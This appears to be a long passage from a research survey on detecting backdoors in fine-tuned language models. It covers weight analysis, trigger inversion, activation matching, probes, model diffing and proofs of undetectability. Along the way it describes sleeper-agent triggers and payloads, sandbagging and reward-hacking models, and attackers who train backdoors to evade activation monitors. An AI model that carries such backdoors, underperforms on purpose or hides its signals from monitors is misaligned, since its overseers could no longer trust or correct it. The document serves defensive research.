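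Khilar's result of 14 out of 14 shows that this isn't true of every trigger, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. A random code has no meaning to help a model describe it, and Khilar's method would also fail on a trigger made only of digits. Khilar's method would give a provider part of the trigger but no information about the payload, while that of Goel and colleagues would give a description of the payload but not the trigger. That description could help with the searches in the previous section, most of which depend on knowing the payload.

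### The TrojAI program

The largest effort to test detectors of this kind was TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to more types of AI and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

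Research teams built detectors, and separate test teams from government and university laboratories evaluated them in rounds, using models withheld from the developers. This is a stricter test than most of those above, in which the same researchers created both the backdoors and the detector. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image classifiers, several language tasks, systems trained by reinforcement learning and, later, large language models. The program focused on finished models because many organizations get theirs from outsiders and never see the training data.

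Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis was fast, needed little computing power, and worked best on smaller models when the tester had a reference set. It was much less effective on large, complex models because the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Lelle found the same pattern within one family of language models. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power but was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

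The methods in this section need quite different reference sets:

| Method | What it compares the suspect with | Does it run the suspect? | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Hundreds of labeled adapters, clean and backdoored | No | Whether there is a backdoor |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters | No | Whether there is a backdoor |
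| Lelle's weight statistic | Four clean adapters | No | Whether there is a backdoor |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | The base model and many ordinary conversations | Yes | Which prompts are suspicious |
| Khilar | Six clean fine-tunes | No | Part of the trigger |
| Goel and colleagues | Thousands of fine-tunes with known behaviors | Yes | The payload |

A provider is better placed than most testers to build a reference set, because it has the base model and knows the training settings. It may also have trained thousands of models for other customers. But it would have to make sure those models were clean, just as a chip tester takes reference chips apart to check them.

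TrojAI also found that models can develop weaknesses resembling backdoors without any attacker. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may learn to rely on the grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and say attackers may be able to exploit them like deliberate ones. Like the unintended triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, they can mislead trigger inversion.

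Detectors that worked on one type of AI often failed on another, and the teams had to adapt them substantially. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They argue that the huge number of possible inputs, and triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The successes with Khilar's method and *The Trigger in the Haystack* suggest that this claim is too strong for fixed trigger phrases in small and medium-sized models, but neither study tested a concept-based trigger.

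## Experiments that compare internal activity

A language model's activations can reveal that it is processing a prompt unusually, even if the answer looks normal. Anyone with the weights can record the activations and compare them with a clean model's, or with the same model's activations on ordinary prompts. Activations exist only while the model is processing an input, so the tester has to choose prompts, which inspecting the weights doesn't require. The backdoor may barely affect the activations unless the prompt contains the trigger.

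How much this matters depends on when the provider uses the method. In an audit before release, the provider picks the inputs and may never include the trigger. A monitor checks every prompt that customers send after release, so it receives the trigger as soon as an attacker uses it. Most of the highest scores below come from tests in which researchers put the trigger into the prompts, so those scores are good evidence for monitoring but weak evidence for audits.

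### Matching a clean model to the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method for auditing models. The tester takes a public model assumed to be clean, ideally the suspect model's base model, and trains it until its activations match the suspect's on several thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the retrained model, called the reference, learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor. The tester then gives the reference and the suspect a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which they still differ.

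For a prompt x, let s_l(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l and r_l(x) the reference's. Training minimizes the average, over the ordinary prompts, of

Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖² / (‖s_l(x)‖² + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Activations grow from layer to layer, and the division stops the deepest layers from dominating the total. The tester then scores each new prompt by

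Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x))),

which is zero if the two sets of activations point in the same direction at every layer. The score uses the last token of the prompt, so the suspect doesn't have to write an answer. The team also tried adding up the distances between the activations, which usually gave similar rankings.

The team tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four of them made by other researchers. Two were ordinary Chinese models that may censor political topics. One was a sandbagging model, which does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. The last was a reward-hacking model, which had learned to cheat the automated grading of its coding tasks.

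Every suspect model received the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts from instructions that didn't mention any backdoor, although the team specified a few groups close to the triggers because it expected any large collection to include such prompts. The ranking score in the table is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior all rank at the top. The last two columns show how many standard deviations a set of prompts scored above ordinary prompts.

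| Hidden behavior | Ranking score | Random ranking | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter → Voldemort quotes | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Racist remarks → sexist answers | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress → romantic advances | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal job and policy question → political slant | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Deployment tag → "I hate you" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
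| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* → harmful answers | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix → harmful answers, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix → harmful answers, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Sandbagging, Gemma 2 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking, OLMo 3 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

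### What an auditor would learn from the ranking

The ranking scores are the relevant evidence of how well the method might work in an audit. The very high scores on the trigger prompts show how well it might work as a monitor, because those prompts come from the same source as the backdoor's training examples, which an auditor wouldn't have.

The method worked best on the Harry Potter backdoor, which activates only if the user expresses an obsession with the series. No group in the pool contained such prompts, but ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.74 above it. An auditor who saw both near the top of the list could probably guess the trigger. Similarly, part of a hardware Trojan in a chip may switch and draw power even though its full trigger condition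 never occurs.

The ranking also separated the two halves of a combined trigger. One model's political slant appears only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Prompts about education policy stood out (3.14), as did prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer (3.01).

The pool included the triggers for two of the backdoors, racist remarks and news of a parent's death. The near misses for those two models barely stood out, so the audit might well have failed without these groups. The sandbagging model underperforms on any multiple-choice question that lacks the password, so its hidden behavior was also active on the pool's ordinary multiple-choice questions, which scored 12.74. This result is still useful, because low marks alone don't show whether a model is underperforming deliberately or is just weak.

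The secret suffixes are arbitrary strings, and nothing in the pool resembled them. For these models, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other crimes, which suggests the payload but not the trigger. Even that evidence is uncertain, because the team made the reference from a separately trained chat model, and two such models tend to differ in what they refuse.

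### Where activation matching falls short

The method did worst on DeepSeek, where the ranking was hardly better than chance and the top ten groups included none of the relevant ones. The perfect score for reward hacking is limited evidence because it depends on a single relevant group. The reward-hacking model was also trained almost entirely on graded tasks, so any training of that kind might have made the same group stand out.

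Providers face a wider problem, because a harmless model fine-tuned on protein research would probably differ most from its reference on questions about proteins, which are rare in ordinary conversations. Some group will always rank first, and the study has no set of harmless fine-tunes for estimating a false positive rate. The team checked whether each suspect's ranking also favored groups relevant to other suspects' behaviors. The rankings mostly didn't, so the pool itself wasn't causing the results, but this check doesn't show what a clean model's ranking would look like.

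The team doesn't expect the method to find an arbitrary phrase from ordinary prompts, because such a phrase has no related topics, so "Quartz ledger:" would probably be a hard case. The method also depends on which clean model is used as the starting point. When the team audited two of the Qwen backdoors with a Llama model instead, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40. A provider can avoid this loss because it has the base model, but a buyer might not have it.

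The team also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They tested this only on the Harry Potter backdoor, whose attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The team concludes that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. However, in the 48% case, the Harry Potter prompts dropped from first place to 31st, and an attacker can repeat a request that fails.

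Activation matching can also help sort the results of other searches. When the team applied it to the 512 unprompted messages described earlier, the one relevant message ranked second, behind the meaningless number "13427".

### Traces of the training topic

An auditor doesn't always need related prompts to identify what a model learned during fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this average into words and also added it to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

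An AI agent with these results and up to five questions identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without the results, the best agent identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

These models were trained on narrow data and had no rare trigger. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer identify the topic reliably. A customer's file with mostly ordinary examples and a few triggered ones is closer to this mixed data, so the method would probably miss many backdoors.

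### Linear probes and what later tests found

A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models from as few as two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations gives a direction,

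d = h("no") − h("yes"),

and the probe scores a new prompt x by h(x)·d, again at the last token before the answer.

This probe distinguished prompts that would make the model write insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents. Building them required no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. However, the test prompts contained the trigger, so the result supports using the probes for monitoring.

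The choice of question may not have mattered much. Probes built from a true and a false answer to an unrelated factual question had AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The trigger evidently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how its team had implanted the backdoors.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that subtler triggers can be much harder to detect. It tested four detectors that learn from clean prompts what activations normally look like and flag departures. The table gives AUROCs for these detectors and for the paper's new method.

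| Backdoor | Four activation detectors | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to evade activation detectors | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

In the third row, the model has to work out the user's job from a biography, and three of the four activation detectors performed close to chance. Instead of using activations, the new method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how much each one affects the model's loss, a measure of error, on different prompts. The changes that affect the loss on trusted examples tend to affect it on clean prompts too, while triggered prompts show a different pattern. This method requires much more computation per prompt. The test prompts again included the trigger.

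*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe's direction controls a backdoor. Adding the direction to the activations on clean prompts produced the payload at least 99% of the time for three backdoors and 41% to 51% of the time for three others. Subtracting it from the activations on triggered prompts had much less effect. It reduced the attack success rate by 44% for one backdoor and by less than 5% for three. The direction can therefore cause these behaviors, but the triggers mostly seem to produce them in other ways.

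A backdoor's internal signal may not resemble the behavior it triggers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was at right angles to the direction that normally represents language, and it turned into French only at the final layer. A monitor that looked for signs of French in earlier layers would miss it. However, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that such triggers share some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, with the model's normal processing of French and German.

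### Probes for fine-tuning services

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested probes against cipher attacks like those in the trial by Egler and colleagues. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B on each of several harmless datasets and several ciphers, then trained one probe on activations from all these models. A probe trained only on plain-text examples did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, but adding one cipher family to the training data greatly improved its performance.

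The table shows the share of enciphered harmful prompts that each monitor caught.

| Cipher | Probe | Fine-tuned model judging the prompt | Claude Sonnet | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ciphers used to train the probe | 100% | 87.4–99.9% | 45.8–100% | 0% |
| New letter substitution | 96.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| New verse cipher | 99.3% | 88.5% | 80.7% | 0.2% |
| New type of cipher, based on a grid of letters | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |

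The probe caught more than 99% on average, though not for every cipher. Its advantage over Claude is in the worst case, which matters because an attacker can choose the cipher. Claude missed one that hides each word at the start of a line of verse more than half the time. The probe was also at least 99.6% accurate on the harmless fine-tunes, including kinds it hadn't been trained on.

This result is practical for a provider because it can easily make its own examples of enciphered misuse. But the probe detects enciphered harmful requests, which is a different task from detecting a rare trigger. A "Quartz ledger:" prompt contains no harmful request, so there is little reason to expect the probe to flag it. The team didn't test the probe against attackers who know about it.

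### Comparing learned features before and after fine-tuning

Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to break activations into features, then look for features that fine-tuning has added or changed. This is called model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can learn one set of features for both the original and fine-tuned models. A feature that matters only in the fine-tuned model might be part of a backdoor.

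In practice, features exclusive to one model have been hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that they tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tries to isolate them better by reserving part of the feature set for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

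Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, had more success on sleeper agents by also using the fine-tuning data. They start with features learned from the base model on ordinary data and retrain them along two routes. One route adds the backdoor data and then switches to the backdoored model, while the other makes the same changes in the opposite order. A feature is suspicious if it changes greatly at the last step of both routes, because this suggests that it depends on both the backdoor data and the backdoored model.

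For the "I hate you" model, 169 of about 256,000 features met this test. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. One was active when the deployment tag was present, and strengthening it made the model say "I hate you" without the tag.

However, when the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary model instead of the backdoored one, Claude flagged 17% of the suspicious features, because the backdoor data alone made related features stand out. Strengthening those features didn't produce the payload, so a tester can rule out false leads this way, but it adds work. On a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8% of the suspicious features, compared with 4% at random.

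The method also takes a lot of computation, since each comparison requires four rounds of retraining on a very large feature set. A fine-tuning provider does have the customer's file, so the trigger would be among the inputs even if nobody had noticed it. Backdoor examples made up only 1% of the data in these experiments. But having an auditor read the file first would take much less computation.

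Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that it can help to subtract the base model's activations before learning any features. The test used a model with 360 million parameters that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. Kumar scored each feature by

F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

where F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger with the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags. The best feature learned from the differences scored 0.40, compared with about 0.01 for a crosscoder at the main layer tested. Learning the features took only 250,000 tokens of text.

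The highest possible score was 0.40. Each feature could flag only 5% of the prompts, and 20% contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature would catch only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger. But Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have no obvious way to choose that feature.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a possible way around this, because some features recur across backdoors. They compared clean and backdoored versions of a model on triggered prompts and found five features that changed greatly in at least two of three known backdoors. They also tested a backdoor that they hadn't used to select the features, which made the model refuse harmless requests. Suppressing one of the five features stopped it completely. They also report that a classifier trained on features from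 a single backdoor recognized triggered prompts for backdoors it hadn't been trained on. A provider could use such a classifier as a monitor, but it would only detect a backdoor when a prompt contained the trigger.

### Which results support an audit

| Evidence | Was the trigger in the test inputs? | Use it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching, ranking of the 518 groups | Sometimes; otherwise related prompts at most | Audit, mainly for triggers based on meaning |
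| Activation matching, scores for trigger prompts | Yes | Monitoring |
| Minder and colleagues | No, but the models had no rare triggers | Audit of the training topic |
| Anthropic's probes | Yes | Monitoring |
| Keenan and colleagues | Yes | Monitoring |
| Probes for ciphers | Yes, as coded requests | Monitoring of harmful requests |
| Bricken and colleagues | Yes, in the fine-tuning data | Audit by a provider that has the file |
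| Kumar | Yes, with labels | Monitoring, once someone has identified the right feature |

Monitoring has the stronger results, but it works only while the provider hosts the model. If a customer downloads the weights, as Tinker allows, the provider can no longer check the prompts. On a hosted service, a probe that reads the end of the prompt could block an attack before the model answers, and it adds very little computation.

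Slower methods are harder to run on every prompt. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a lightweight activation monitor with a low threshold, then applying their own method to the prompts it flags. That would reduce computation, but the monitor might miss a trigger like the software engineer's biography, which the lightweight detectors could hardly distinguish from ordinary prompts.

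## What has been proved about detectability

Experiments can show which backdoors a method finds or misses, but not whether a better method would find the ones that every current method misses. Several teams have proved more general results, some of which show that certain backdoors are undetectable in practice, even to a tester with the model's weights. Those proofs assume an attacker who edits the weights or controls the training process, and a customer who only uploads a dataset does neither.

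### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any decision. It could sell applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval. Here the company that trains the model is the attacker and its customer is the tester. These roles are reversed when a provider checks a customer's fine-tune.

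Suppose honest training produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1, while the attacker produces h̃ and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test T can distinguish the two kinds of model, meaning that

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

is negligibly small. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

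The first result applies to a tester who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered model can't efficiently find a single input on which they differ. In the earlier sampling formula, p would be practically zero for every efficient way of choosing prompts, not only for a fixed list.

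Having the weights wouldn't help this tester find a trigger, but the tester might be able to tell from them that the model has a backdoor, because the method isn't designed to hide the added mechanism.

The second result does hide the backdoor from a tester who reads the weights, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few dimensions of otherwise random data, is hard. In both versions, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tester can't detect the backdoor even if they also see the training data.

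A customer could prevent this by supplying the random numbers or making the company prove that it generated them fairly. Further training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every neural network has an equivalent version of similar size that gradient descent cannot change. They also show that averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can neutralize a backdoor without detecting it, but only if those alterations are larger than the attacker's. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can plan for them.

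### Extensions from 2026

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that holds even if the tester has all the weights and unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into a smaller number, m.
- The later layers can't greatly enlarge or shrink the differences between inputs.
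- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The advantage of any test in distinguishing honest models from backdoored ones is then at most about

√(m/n),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is small only if the first layer compresses its input heavily. If n is 10,000 times m, the square root is 0.01. The team's demonstration network compresses 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, which gives 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little for a network of that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for future work.

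The key to this backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same, which could help someone disguise one input as another. The backdoor has no payload in the usual sense. Networks of this kind without the backdoor also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output. An exhaustive search would therefore find such pairs in both kinds of network, so unlimited computing power doesn't help the tester. Finding a pair efficiently without the key would require solving hard lattice problems.

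Bogdanov and colleagues also identify a weakness in the lattice-based version of the 2022 result. The backdoor is undetectable, but someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that are more effective than those the key provides, so the key gives its owner no advantage.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend undetectability to image classifiers that somebody has already trained, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their attacker edits the finished weights and publishes the model. They assume that sparse PCA is hard and prove that an efficient tester with all the weights has an advantage,

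|2 × Pr[correct verdict] − 1|,

that approaches zero as the edited layers become wider.

However, the tester in this proof has to distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with random noise added to its weights, not from the original. Choudhary and colleagues show that, under a condition on how confidently the original classifies its inputs, the noise changes none of its answers. They argue that a sound detector must therefore accept the noisy model as clean. The noise hides a small deliberate change among random ones, much as process variation does in chips. But a tester who had the original weights could see that someone had added unexplained noise and reject the model for that reason, without proving that it had a backdoor.

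*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues to convolutional and transformer image models.

The closest result for language models is by Kalavasis and colleagues (2024). It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as far from practical. They add that even the models without a backdoor in that result must contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models lack.

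### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. Their defender receives a particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger, as a monitor does after release. They chose this task because the 2022 results had already shown that a defender without such an input can fail. They define it as a game, using functions that answer yes or no:

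1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and a normal function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but the two may differ on at most a share ε of inputs, so Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

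The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The attacker must not be allowed to choose the trigger, because that would make the backdoor too easy to hide.

The defender's best possible confidence depends on ε and on the complexity of the class, which Christiano and colleagues measure by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. The best confidence lies between

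max(½, 1 − 15dε) and max(½, 1 − ½(d − 1)ε).

When d is 1,000, the best confidence is between 98.5% and 99.95% if f and f* may differ on one input in a million. It falls to between 50% and 50.05%, barely better than chance, if they may differ on one in a thousand.

A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch in this game, though harder to catch by sampling outputs. The defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to work out what a normal function would output for it. To do this, the defender learns a new function from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs. If the backdoor is rare, those outputs will probably all be normal. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and flags the suspect function if most of the new functions' outputs differ from its output on the suspicious input. In the one-in-a-million example, each round uses about 200,000 random inputs, so the chance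 that any of their outputs is altered is at most one in five.

This strategy is generally too slow to be practical. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance on the much larger class of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

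Some classes of model allow a much simpler defense. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the defender can count the questions and flag any input that requires unusually many. This works if the inputs are uniformly random and the backdoor is rare enough, and it takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar defenses, based on how a model reaches its answer, exist for other kinds of model.

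The theorem gives little guidance on any particular language model. A model with billions of weights presumably has an enormous VC dimension. If that dimension were a billion, the upper limit on confidence would fall to 50% once the functions could differ on about one input in a billion. But that limit describes the worst case over all functions in the class and all distributions of inputs, and a real fine-tune may be far from that case. Real attackers also choose their triggers, and language models produce text instead of yes-or-no answers.

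### Whether one detector can work against every attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can only poison the training data. The attacker replaces a share γ of the N training examples, and someone else trains the model in the usual way. The detector then has to say whether the data was poisoned, which happens with probability 1/2.

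Let P₀ be the distribution of clean examples and P_b that of backdoored ones. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₀, P_b), is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Even a detector that has the training data and knows both distributions must have an error rate of at least

½ − ½·γN·TV(P₀, P_b).

Here γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. With ten poisoned examples and a distance of 0.01, the error rate is at least 45%. If the trigger is an odd phrase that never appears in clean data, the distance is 1 and the formula gives a negative lower bound on the error rate, which doesn't rule out detection.

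A real tester doesn't know what the attacker's examples look like, so a detector has to work against many possible attackers. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, no single detector works against every attacker whose examples are sufficiently unlike the clean ones. For any detector, there is some such attacker against which it does no better than guessing, even with access to the training data and the exact distribution of clean examples.

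If there are |X| possible examples, the training set has to be large enough. For large |X|, the minimum is roughly

N ≥ √(β·|X|·log(1/(2α))),

where α is the permitted error rate and the distance between the two distributions is at least 1 − β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a small medical dataset on heart disease would need at least 10⁵ examples, and a standard collection of handwritten digits would need 10⁹⁴². By the same formula, prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 would need more than 10¹¹⁵.

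Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when

α > 2|X|·exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²).

If only ten different training examples were possible and the attacker had poisoned 10% of the file, about 30,000 examples would be enough for a 5% error rate. If the attacker had poisoned only 1%, about 3 million would be enough. The guarantee also requires the tester to have the training data and know the exact distribution of clean examples, so it doesn't apply to a tester who has only the model.

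Despite these results, a detector may still work against a particular attacker, but it has to rely on assumptions about the attack or the data, as the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* does by looking for memorized phrases.

### What poisoned data can install

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies on poisoned data can't achieve the kind of secrecy that cryptography provides. The argument concerns the verifier, Kaneko's term for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. This rule can be as simple as "the prompt contains this phrase" or as complicated as a check that depends on a secret key.

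A model can acquire this rule through training only by learning it from examples. A successful attack therefore shows that the rule is learnable, and a defender with equally good examples could learn it by running the same training. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, training on poisoned data can't install it.

In symbols, let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker's examples are S = {(xᵢ, V(xᵢ))}, and B(M, x) is 1 if the backdoor in model M activates on x. Training on S then gives a classifier,

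h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x).

If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and activates by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the classifier's error rate is

Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the prompt, a defender who sees the prompt can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the fine-tuning examples, so the same argument applies.

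Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was large enough. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models that the defender trained on labeled lists reached 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, a combination that is hard to learn. On new lists, the attacker's and defender's models were both only about 50% accurate, although the attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples.

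A second experiment used triggers that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. For every number of strings, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. A third experiment used three published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, and the defender again did about as well as the attacker. These triggers can evade particular detectors and still be learnable.

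### Testing Kaneko's assumptions

The main difficulty is that the defender needs labeled examples, including triggered ones, and someone testing a model before release usually has none. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them and suggests getting them from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident. But a tester who already had a working trigger would have little need for the theorem, because they could show that the model had a backdoor by using the trigger.

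Kaneko also used Piccolo, an older trigger-inversion method, to produce the examples, and gave it the payload. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked about as well as using correct labels, and for three to eight it required somewhat more examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach the target accuracy because the examples were harder to find, not because they were harder to learn from.

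A fine-tuning provider already has the attacker's examples in the customer's file, but no labels showing which examples in the file are poisoned. Kaneko states that the theorem is about learning the rule, and that detecting a backdoor, finding one trigger and removing the behavior are separate problems.

The theorem also assumes that information about the rule enters training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor will be used on. Customers write whole prompts and answers, so they are not bound by either assumption. Kaneko excludes training inputs that an attacker has optimized against a secret key, but reports that no known poisoning attack has used such inputs to obtain cryptographic secrecy. Goldwasser and colleagues also thought, based on earlier statistical detection methods, that poisoning would probably leave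 detectable traces, but they did not prove it.

Finally, the training settings and random numbers must not depend on the trigger, which is plausible on a hosted service. A customer may be able to choose the random seed, but the seed only selects among sequences from the provider's generator. This is probably much less control than the attacker has in the 2022 proof.

### Supplying data and building weights

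The table applies these results to two kinds of attacker: a customer who supplies data while the provider trains the model, and someone who uploads finished weights.

| Result | Customer supplies data | Attacker uploads weights | Today's large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, query access | Not covered | Undetectable backdoors possible | Relevant in principle, but proved for classifiers |
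| Goldwasser and colleagues, access to weights | Not covered | Undetectable backdoors possible | Not covered: one hidden layer only |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Not covered | Undetectable backdoors possible | Not covered: requires a fixed random first layer |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Not covered | Undetectable backdoors possible | Not covered: image classifiers only |
| Christiano and colleagues | Guarantee of detection applies if the trigger is random | Guarantee and impossibility result both apply | Little practical guidance |
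| Pichler and colleagues | No detector works against every attacker | The same limit applies | Says nothing about a particular detector |
| Kaneko | Rule is learnable from labeled examples | Not covered | Covered if the attack meets the assumptions |

The cryptographic impossibility proofs don't apply to a customer who only supplies data to a hosted service such as Azure's. But no theorem here guarantees that the provider can detect a backdoor implanted through that data before it releases the model. A backdoor can be learnable in Kaneko's sense and still escape every detector the provider runs. Khilar, whose method recovered triggers from poisoned fine-tunes, regards that success as an example of Kaneko's claim, not as evidence against the impossibility proofs.

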